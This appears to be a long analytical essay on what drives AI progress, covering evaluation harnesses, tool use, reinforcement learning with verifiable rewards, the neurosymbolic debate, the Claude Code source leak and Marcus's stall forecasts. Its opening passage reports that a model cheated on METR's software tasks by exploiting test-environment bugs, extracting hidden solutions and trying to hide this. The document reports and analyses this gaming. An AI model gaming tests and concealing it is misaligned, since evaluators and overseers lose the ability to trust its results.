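A model that can act on its surroundings may find a way to pass a test without doing the work. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of METR's software tasks. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

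The estimate depends enormously on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR (2026) considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts removes several of the most informative long tasks.

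These attempts are false acceptances too, but while a lucky guess passes a weak test by chance, an agent that can read files and run commands may look for the flaw. The share f then depends on the agent's skill and on how long it has to look. Extra attempts can make this worse, because the search ends with an accepted answer as soon as one attempt at cheating succeeds.

Developers can make cheating harder by keeping the tests out of the agent's reach. Epoch AI runs the Erdős agent and the proof checker in separate containers, with no network access, and the checker starts from its own trusted copy of the statement. This works well when the full requirement can be written as a Lean statement. In ordinary software, an agent can still pass every hidden test and leave out something that nobody thought to test.

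### Checking work that has no formal test

No checker like Lean's kernel exists for the decision about the second ferry terminal. A system could generate 1,000 proposals and have language models choose one, but this would help only if the models' judgments kept tracking real quality as the number of proposals grew. Almost any sensible judge might do better than chance with a few proposals, but a search through many is more likely to turn up a bad one that the judge wrongly rates highly.

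Researchers could test this on work that experts can grade slowly, such as research plans, or on forecasts that events will settle within a year. A model would produce sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates for each task, and the judges would pick the best from each set. Experts who didn't know how each pick was chosen would then grade it. If the experts' grades rose along with the judges' scores, checking would be working without a formal test. If the judges' scores kept rising while the experts' grades levelled off or fell, the search would be exploiting the judges. The experiment should also include a single answer from a stronger model at the same total cost, which may be a better use of the money.

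OpenAI's manuscripts allow a more exact test of model judges, because mathematicians can eventually establish whether a proof is right. The judges could rate a random sample of the unformalised papers before experts refereed them. The most useful result would be the share of wrong proofs that the judges accepted, broken down by difficulty. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time and users want 95% of the accepted answers to be right. Even a judge that never rejected a right answer could then accept only about three of every 1,000 wrong ones. A judge that met this standard on mathematics would still have to meet it on other work, and again whenever developers replaced the model it was checking.

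Researchers should test revision separately, because the agents that worked on the two unpublished AI papers mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. The test should give some agents the drafts with the critiques and others the same drafts without them, allow both groups equal computation, and have experts judge whether the faults are gone.

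## How much of the gain comes from outside the model

Search engines, interpreters and verifiers all improve results on some tasks, but it's harder to separate their share of the overall progress from that of better networks. Researchers can study this in three ways. Running one model in different harnesses shows what the surrounding software adds, but only relative to the harness it replaces. Running a current model with its tools switched on and off shows what it loses without them. Following one kind of task over several years shows whether newer models still need an aid that older ones relied on, but not how they came to do without it.

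### The same model in a different harness

In February 2026, METR tested whether its harnesses were making models look weaker than they are. It measures most time horizons with two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. ReAct, the simpler of METR's two, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

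METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. It compared them with a bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times to show how much an estimate depends on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's harness, may have been slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

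METR also tested whether the token budget was limiting Claude Code. Raising it from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary time horizon. Some failures suggested that the products were poorly suited to a test with no human present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

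The result doesn't prove the harnesses are equally good. Time horizon estimates are very uncertain, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. METR also ran GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in Codex.

### Why a leaderboard gave the opposite impression

Gundlach and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of its models in more than one harness and records the cost of each run. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general harness to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of that progress.

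They also asked whether models or harnesses explained more of the variation in scores. They first converted each accuracy p to

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 94% to 95% then counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The benchmark and the logarithm of the price together explained about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the harness improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model.

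This is compatible with METR's result, because the studies measured different things. METR held the token budget fixed within each of its original comparisons and measured how long a task the agent could complete. Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy at a given price, so a harness that wasted money scored badly even if it eventually found the answer. They also mostly compared specialist harnesses with one general harness, which may have suited some tasks badly. METR's general harnesses already let the model use tools and react to their output, which may have left less to improve.

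Neither study compared models with tools to models without them. Even the leaderboard's general harness let models write and run Python, and Gundlach and colleagues say that many specialist harnesses would have looked amazing next to a baseline without tools.

The finding also doesn't mean that harnesses caused most of the progress in AI. Better models often cost more to run, so holding the price constant removes some of their advantage. The share of variation explained also depends on what is in the data. If every model on a leaderboard came out in the same month, the models might explain very little of the variation, even if they were all far better than models from two years earlier.

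CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing scientific papers, shows how much the baseline matters. METR found no gain from running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but on CORE-Bench the same switch raised its score by 36 percentage points. These are the scores before the grading corrections, in percent, with one of them inferred from the statement that Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse in Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent, the team's harness | Claude Code |
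|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | About 42 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

Compared with the older model in the team's harness, CORE-Agent, changing either the model or the harness alone lowered the score by about nine points, but changing both raised it by 27. The 27 points therefore can't sensibly be divided between the model and the harness. The post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Two other Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, gained 14 and 18 points from switching to Claude Code.

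### Planning, memory and other differences between harnesses

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that ran five models in three harnesses on the general-assistant tasks also used in the reliability study. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% in its best harness and 56% in its worst. This 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only six points.

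Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, which is what we should see if harnesses are going to shrink. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for the weakest model and three for Opus. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the pattern might differ for models that can reason at length.

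It's also unclear whether Opus benefited from planning, from different tools, or from both. Two of the harnesses made the model plan before acting and gave it a search tool and a text editor. The third was a simple loop with a web browser and no text editor. The two planning harnesses had nearly the same estimated effect on Opus, so most of the gap was between them and the simple loop.

A harness can also make a large difference without adding any tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old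 material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the standard harness to compare developers on equal terms and the second harness to show what a model can do with its own developer's features.

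These gains don't clearly support either side of the dispute. The software supplied no facts, calculations or checks, so the gains are poor evidence that networks need symbolic tools. But the model wouldn't have scored as well without software to manage its memory. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness also tested them under conditions they weren't trained for.

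### The same model with and without tools

Developers publish some of the best evidence on tools in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives scores with and without tools for several models on Humanity's Last Exam, and for Opus 5 on ArXivMath, a set of problems taken from recent research papers. The notes in *Humanity's Last Exam* give a pair of scores for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for its V4 Pro model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has older pairs for AIME, a school mathematics competition.

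| Type of task | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Research maths with a definite answer (ArXivMath) | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 0.5 |
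| School competition maths (AIME 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 100 | 5.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 100 | 13.0 |

Tools made almost no difference to Opus 5 on ArXivMath. The gain was equivalent to one more correct answer out of 196, from four attempts at each of 49 problems. The AIME gains are larger, but they come from older models, and the scores with tools are already at the maximum. On Humanity's Last Exam, the Claude models could search the web as well as run code. Tools also help a lot when a model has to find and cite sources. For example, search halved Claude's hallucination rate on HalluHard.

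On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 8.1 points to Opus 4.8's score, while upgrading to Opus 5 without tools added 6.5. Tools added a similar 8.4 points to Opus 5's score, so the two gains were nearly independent. Tools therefore helped slightly more than one upgrade, but two upgrades of that size would add more than tools did. These results support the view that tools matter, but not that nearly all the progress comes from them.

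DeepSeek's gain was about twice Claude's. A model that starts with a lower score has more room to improve, but DeepSeek's tools may also have been better suited to the exam. DeepSeek didn't describe them, so we can't tell whether they were. Like Grok 4's scores, Claude's don't separate the effect of search from that of code execution.

A model with web access may also find the exam answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had another model review the transcripts, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Scores can also differ slightly depending on how a developer runs the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Opus 5 at 63.6% with tools, about a point below Anthropic's figure.

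Many published scores with tools have no matching score without them. On the same exam, OpenAI reports only Astra's score with tools, 57.2%, so readers can't tell how much the tools helped. OpenAI's table also lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses. Astra used OpenAI's own harness, according to a footnote.

Switching off a model's tools shows what that model can do alone, but the result may underestimate what a network trained to work alone could do. A model trained to search whenever it is unsure may do worse without search than it would have done with different training.

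### The mathematical olympiad from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, whose kernel checked each step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic program for geometry. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than human contestants get.

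A year later, the gold-medal systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points with proofs written in ordinary mathematical English. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said its model had worked without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind said its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, had worked in natural language from start to finish within the competition's time limit. Google DeepMind's description rules out a translation into Lean, but doesn't by itself rule out the use of an ordinary code interpreter.

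The public version of Deep Think doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* says this version can run code and search the web in the Gemini app, but is a variation of the olympiad model. Google DeepMind said the olympiad system explored several solutions in parallel and received general hints and a collection of worked solutions. These could count as external aids, although none of them formally checked the proofs.

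The clearest result is from 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 that year's problems without tools or an agent harness and had it write four solutions to each. Three language models judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave all six full marks, for a total of 42 points. The gold-medal cutoff was 29. One attempt had reached the limit of 256,000 output tokens, so Anthropic reran it with less thinking.

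The problems and graders changed every year, so the scores don't measure the rate of progress precisely. But those changes can't explain such a large change in method. Formal software was an essential part of the 2024 system, and by 2026 a model could do better on its own. This is strong evidence against the idea that networks will always need a symbolic checker to write difficult proofs. The newer proofs lack Lean's guarantee of correctness, though, so a person has to check them.

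### How a checker changes the weights

A model that needs no checker during an exam may still have learned from one, through training on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 with a version of this called GRPO, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.
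3. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. The training method adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

The comparison uses a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The reward doesn't identify which step of the model's reasoning was good, but over many problems, steps that tend to lead to right answers become more common.

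In effect, this moves part of the search into training. The developer uses a check to train the model to give good answers more often, instead of generating eight answers for every user and keeping one that passes. After training, the user pays to generate only one answer, but nothing checks it.

### Does the training add ability or concentrate it?

If all eight answers are wrong, they all receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This kind of training may therefore only make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally.

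In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and then usually overtook them, solving a wider range of problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made existing solutions more likely, while reducing the variety of approaches the models tried. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new approaches.

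One objection is that a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning, and they saw a similar pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a maths answer only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. How strong this result is depends on how well the judge recognised bad reasoning.

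Another reply is that the earlier training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The improvement was largest where the original was weak. On some tasks the original already did well, training did little or nothing to widen the range of problems the model could solve. This suggests that training can add ability under some conditions, but failing every attempt doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of solving a problem.

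Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Suppose that training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 1,000 to one in two. The original model could already produce the solution, but a user with one attempt would almost never see it. Someone asking what the network had learned before this training can reasonably say the ability was already there, and someone who wants to use the model can just as reasonably call it new.

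Part of the gain comes from the checker, whether training concentrates ability the model already has or adds new ability. In the first case the checker identifies which of the model's guesses are worth keeping, and in the second it provides the signal that makes the new ability possible. But in most maths training the checker only compares a final answer with a reference, so the reasoning has to come from the network.

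### An experiment to divide the credit

To separate these contributions, researchers could start with two generations of base models from the same developer. They would train one copy of each on verifiable rewards and another by imitation of worked solutions, using the same problems and amount of computation. They would then test all four copies on new problems under these conditions:

- no tools
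- an interpreter only
- a search engine only
- both tools in a simple loop
- both tools in a specialist harness
- many attempts with a verifier, but no other tools

Each condition would have the same spending limit per problem. The test should include short calculations, questions that need recent facts, proofs, and long projects that experts grade without knowing which system did them. A single average would hide the differences that matter most.

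The Shapley value is one way to divide the credit between two improvements. It averages what each improvement adds when it comes first and when it comes second. On Humanity's Last Exam, moving from Opus 4.8 without tools to Opus 5 with tools added 14.9 points. The new model added 6.5 points when it came before the tools and 6.8 when it came after them, so its share is about 6.7 points and the tools' share is about 8.2. This split is a sensible summary because the order hardly matters.

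On CORE-Bench, the same method attributes about 13.5 points each to the model and the harness. Each share is the average of a loss of nine points in one order and a gain of 36 in the other, so neither order produces a 13.5-point gain in practice. When the order matters this much, researchers should report the score for every combination of model and harness instead of a single split.

If the newer base model beat the older one by a wide margin in this experiment with imitation training and no tools, most of the gain would have come from the network. If it was ahead only after training on verifiable rewards, or only with a verifier, the sceptics could argue that progress depended on outside checks. If the imitation-trained copies matched those trained on verifiable rewards when given many attempts and a verifier, training on verifiable rewards would look more like an efficient form of search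 than a source of new ability.

Outsiders can test this on a small scale using models with publicly available weights. Only the developers of the strongest systems have those systems' base models and the records of which checkers they used in training.

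## Whether today's systems are the hybrids the sceptics asked for

Even if a tool accounts for much of a gain, the sceptics can claim credit only if a language model with that tool is the kind of hybrid they called for, and they haven't settled what a hybrid is. Scientific American calls the definition of neurosymbolic AI "blurry" and quotes Marcus as saying that the term covers "a very large universe" of which researchers have explored only a tiny part.

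### Six ways to combine networks and symbols

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, sorted neurosymbolic designs into six types in his 2022 article "The Third AI Summer". They differ in where the symbols come in and which part is in charge:

| Design | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in, symbols out | A network turns words into more words, with no symbolic reasoning in between | A bare language model |
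| Symbolic program calls a network | A search program asks a network to judge the options | AlphaGo |
| Network feeds a symbolic program | A network turns raw data, such as a photograph, into symbols, and a program reasons about them | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner |
| Symbols used in training | Symbolic software produces the training examples, and the network then works alone | Lample and Charton's network for solving integrals |
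| Rules built into the network | Developers translate logical rules into the network's structure or its training penalty | Logic Tensor Networks |
| Network calls a symbolic program | The network hands part of a problem to a reasoning program | ChatGPT with the calculation service Wolfram Alpha |

The Concept Learner uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Jiayuan Mao, its lead author, told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while her approach reaches 92% with 1% as many.

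A language model that calls Python belongs in the last row because it decides whether to use the tool, as a lecture from UNC Charlotte explains. Program-Aided Language Models are closer to a network that feeds a symbolic program, because they always passed the model's program to an interpreter.

Proof-checked mathematics can fit three of the designs. In AlphaProof's search, a network proposed steps and Lean checked them, so a symbolic program was calling a network, as in AlphaGo. When an agent writes a proof and controls when to submit it to Lean, a network is calling a symbolic program. A model that was trained on the results of Lean's checks but now runs without Lean is closest to the design that uses symbols only in training.

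Kautz's scheme is useful for describing systems, but it can't show whether the sceptics were right, because it includes the bare language model. D'Avila Garcez excludes that case. In his view, symbolic inputs and outputs don't make a network neurosymbolic, nor does writing it in Python. He also distinguishes neurosymbolic integration, which builds reasoning into the network, from hybrid systems, in which a network exchanges information with a symbolic component. Kautz's current research is narrower than his scheme. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* describes its subject as giving language models "the ability to use formal reasoning tools".

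### The four steps of 2020

Marcus wanted more than a tool. In "The Next Decade in AI", Marcus set out four requirements for robust AI:

1. An architecture that combines learning with symbolic operations over variables.
2. Large stores of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, with basic ideas about time, space and causality built in from the start.
3. Reasoning that draws new conclusions from this knowledge.
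4. Cognitive models, which are internal records of particular people, objects and events that the system updates as things change.

Today's systems meet the first requirement better than the others, at least if a code interpreter outside the network counts. Marcus predicted in 2020 that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to work largely without symbol manipulation. The spread of code execution supports his prediction.

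The second requirement is only partly met. A search engine gives a model access to far more facts than the 25 million axioms in Cyc. But Marcus also wanted general rules that a program could apply, such as that some liquid will probably escape if its bottle breaks. He and two colleagues had written axioms about containers, including one that objects can't overlap in space. They hoped a program could use such axioms to work out that water in a kettle with its lid on can only come out of the spout. A language model can often work this kind of thing out, but it relies on its weights or on retrieved prose instead of explicit axioms.

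Today's systems reason over explicit knowledge only in some cases. Lean, planning programs and Python apply exact rules, but only to what the model or a person gives them. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but people first had to translate the play into logic by hand. Marcus thought that a system that could do this translation itself and reason as well as Cyc would be a major breakthrough.

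Today's systems fall furthest short on cognitive models. When a reader learns that somebody put two books on an empty shelf and then added another, the reader updates a mental picture of the shelf to three books. Some harnesses keep a similar record outside the network, as MAKER did by passing the position of the discs from one step to the next. Such records usually cover one narrow task, and GPT-5.5's errors about game worlds suggest that the network's own tracking is unreliable.

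Marcus called this requirement his strongest and most central claim. He wrote that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right without understanding what was going on. Today's systems are so much more capable than GPT-2 that his claim looks too strong, unless their networks have formed such models during training. Marcus can reply that he was describing what reliability requires, and that reliability is still poor.

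In his April 2026 post on Claude Code, Marcus wrote that the first part of the four-part programme "has already come to pass" and that the other three would follow in time. So even if the interpreter makes such a system a hybrid, he claims vindication on only one of the four parts.

### What the leaked Claude Code file does

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code by including a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Marcus described one file, print.ts, as a 3,167-line kernel at the centre of the program, and said it did pattern matching that Anthropic couldn't trust to a language model. He thought its design, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, was "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic,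 not because of scaling.

People who have mapped the code describe print.ts differently. *Inside Claude Code* places it in a layer for "headless execution and structured IO". Headless means running without an interactive screen, for example when another program starts Claude Code and collects its output. The `--print` option starts this mode. A programmer who opens Claude Code and types a request gets the interactive mode, which starts in a different part of the program, so print.ts is unlikely to explain why Claude Code works well for them.

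The file is also longer than Marcus said, at about 4,400 lines. The 3,167 figure is the length of a single function, according to gentic.news (2026), which published an AI-generated summary of a programmer's article about the leak. According to the summary, the function handles keyboard interruptions, usage limits and signing in to Amazon's cloud service, among other jobs. It also contains the agent's run loop, the only listed item that comes close to reasoning, but a run loop mainly passes messages between the model and its tools. An AI-generated summary isn't a strong source, though its list fits the description of a layer for running the program.

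Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, gives the same counts of branches and nesting, and presents the 486 as cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many separate paths a computer can take through a piece of code. Programmers usually treat a high value as a warning that the code will be hard to test and maintain. It doesn't measure whether the code reasons. A program that prints ferry tickets could have 486 branches if it handled enough kinds of passenger, vehicle and discount. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess" in a footnote.

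The evidence therefore suggests that print.ts runs the program and manages its input and output, but doesn't reason about the user's problem. The rest of the leaked code relies on both language models and explicit rules. Crosley, a developer who builds on Claude Code, found that it coordinates multiple agents through instructions in the prompt, with no dedicated code. In automatic mode, a separate Claude model classifies each tool call. Language models are doing two jobs that a classical designer might have given to explicit rules. But *Impact Assessment*, an unsigned analysis of the leak, describes a permission system with five modes and a detector for dangerous patterns. These safeguards are symbolic, but they limit what the agent may do and don't help it find a solution.

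The leak can't support the claim about scaling either. The code runs on the user's computer and communicates with a model on Anthropic's servers, so it doesn't show how the model works or why it improved.

Marcus argues more convincingly in the same post that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. Claude Code can run the programs its model writes, along with compilers and tests, and feed the results back to the model. By that argument, it would be a hybrid in the same sense as Code Interpreter, regardless of what print.ts does.

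### Could the prediction have failed?

If any use of ordinary software makes a system a hybrid, every language model on the market is one, since even a chatbot's website checks passwords with explicit if-then rules. Marcus pointed out in a 2020 paper that symbolic operations underlie virtually all software, including the software that runs neural networks. By that standard, GPT-2 was already a hybrid, and no successful product could have counted against his prediction.

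Some of Marcus's examples stretch the term in another direction. His post counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as neurosymbolic. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) acknowledge that AlphaFold is differentiable, meaning that its developers could train it like an ordinary network, but they still consider it very much in the spirit of neurosymbolic AI because its designers built in geometric constraints. But convolution also builds in knowledge about images, so this definition would count convolutional networks as hybrids too. That would make it too broad to be a useful test, since LeCun, who did the seminal work on convolution, is one of the best-known opponents of hybrids.

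In a footnote, Belle and Marcus call it debatable whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. They then "gloss over the point". Marcus's claim about Code Interpreter depends on that point, because a SAT solver exists to do logical inference, whereas an interpreter runs whatever program it is given.

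The sceptics' best reply is that prominent researchers rejected symbolic components outright, so the prediction must have had some content. What the researchers said supports this reply only in part, because the researchers were rejecting different things.

In 2015, Hinton compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists once thought light needed to travel through space. He was denying that thinking requires symbols, which doesn't imply that a network would gain nothing from a calculator. He went further when he called European investment in hybrids a "huge mistake" and compared them to petrol engines. The success of tool-using models counts against those remarks if he meant to include such models. Whether he did is hard to establish, since Marcus noted in 2020 that Hinton hadn't recently written anything lengthy about his reasons.

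Sutton's and LeCun's objections are more compatible with tools. Sutton objected to hand-crafted symbolic parts, though he called them only "probably" a mistake, and LeCun's objection was about how networks *learn*. Neither clearly rules out a general-purpose interpreter outside the network. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, didn't reject symbols outright. After debating Marcus in 2019, he bet that deep learning could achieve something like symbolic computation by very different means from classical AI.

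So the prediction was substantive, as Hinton's attacks on hybrids show most clearly. But several of these researchers were mainly denying that symbols had to be part of a network's reasoning or learning, and a network that calls Python doesn't prove them wrong. They also didn't speak for the whole field. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary.

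### A graded test

For the prediction to be testable, some successful systems must fail to qualify as hybrids. Three questions can separate the cases:

1. **Who wrote the rules?** People may have written rules for the particular subject, or they may have written a general language such as Python and left the model to write the program.
2. **Does the symbolic part do inference?** It should use explicit rules to work out or check something the user needs, such as a sum, a move or a step in a proof. Displaying text and passing messages don't count.
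3. **Does performance collapse without it?** In a fair comparison, the network has to do the symbolic part's work itself. Simply cutting off access to files would stop any programmer from working, and would reveal nothing about reasoning.

A system could count as a hybrid if its symbolic part does inference and its performance collapses without that part. The origin of the rules then shows how close the system is to the hand-crafted kind that Sutton opposes. Here is how the questions apply to three systems:

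| Question | AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad | Language model with Python, on the nine-disc Tower of Hanoi | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules? | People wrote Lean's rules and translated the problems | People wrote Python, and the model wrote the program | Anthropic, reportedly relying heavily on AI-generated code |
| Does the symbolic part do inference? | Yes, Lean checks every step | Yes, the computer works out every move | Apparently not in print.ts, but yes in many of the programs it runs |
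| Does performance collapse without it? | Almost certainly, since the search relied on Lean's checks | Yes, from five successes in five to none | Unknown |

Sceptics and defenders of deep learning largely agree that AlphaProof is a hybrid. Google DeepMind itself described AlphaGeometry, which belongs to the same line of work, as "a neuro-symbolic system". They still disagree about whether such a design is permanently necessary. Claude Opus 5's perfect score on the 2026 olympiad problems suggests that it isn't, at least for problems of that difficulty.

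The model that used Python on the Tower of Hanoi would count as a hybrid for Marcus, Chollet and d'Avila Garcez. Browning and LeCun could answer that the network had learned to use symbols without a built-in symbolic module. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, might also want more. He told Scientific American that neural and symbolic systems should do more than take turns, and taking turns is roughly what happens when a model calls a tool.

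Whether a system counts as a hybrid also depends on the task. Tools barely helped Opus 5 on ArXivMath, so the same kind of system would fail the third question there. It therefore makes more sense to judge a system on each task than to label the whole product.

The parties disagree most about Claude Code, partly because they are looking at different components. Marcus's critics can point to print.ts, which seems to do no inference, while his supporters can point to the compilers and programs that the agent runs. Nobody appears to have tried the comparison that would settle the third question. Researchers could give Claude Code its usual access to files, but make the model predict the output of every program and test instead of running them. If it completed almost as many coding tasks as before, Marcus would be wrong that it is better because it is neurosymbolic, but if it completed far fewer,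 he would be right that symbolic execution matters. Running the same model and tools in a very simple loop would show whether Anthropic's own branching code adds anything.

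## How the stall forecasts and their rivals score

The sceptics asked for hybrids because they expected progress in deep learning to stall without them. Both sides usually call this stall a "wall". It's hard to say whether the forecast came true, because the original texts are often unclear about what would hit the wall, or when.

### Four claims behind one word

A stall forecast can make any of four claims:

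1. **Whole systems will stop improving.** AI products, with all their aids, will do little more next year than they do this year.
2. **Enlarging networks alone will stop paying.** More layers, data and training computation will bring little benefit.
3. **The named weaknesses will persist.** Models will go on inventing facts and failing on reworded problems.
4. **Further progress will need symbolic parts.** Networks will get no further without explicit rules.

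One of these claims can be true while another is false. If making networks larger stopped helping, systems could still improve through tools or better training. A weakness can persist for decades in a product that improves every year. The fourth claim even weakens the first, because if progress needs symbolic parts and developers add them, systems should keep improving. A sceptic who made both claims in 2018 could expect a stall only if developers left those parts out.

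### What the sceptics predicted

In January 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the flexibility of a human mind. He didn't say when progress would stall or how to measure it. He also quoted Chollet, who had said the month before that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Chollet's claim was narrower, because it was about problems that deep learning had already transformed.

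The same paper lists ten weaknesses, but several of its headings include the words "thus far", so they describe the networks of 2018 and don't predict what later ones would do. At least one is outdated. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked a way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition, and gave the example of a "schmister", a sister over 10 but under 21. Today's chatbots easily handle a newly defined word, although the definition is in their input and doesn't change their weights.

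His Nautilus essay of March 2022 was more specific. He wrote, "We may already be running into scaling limits", and named toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense as measures on which larger models had begun to falter. He did not say how much improvement on these measures would prove him wrong.

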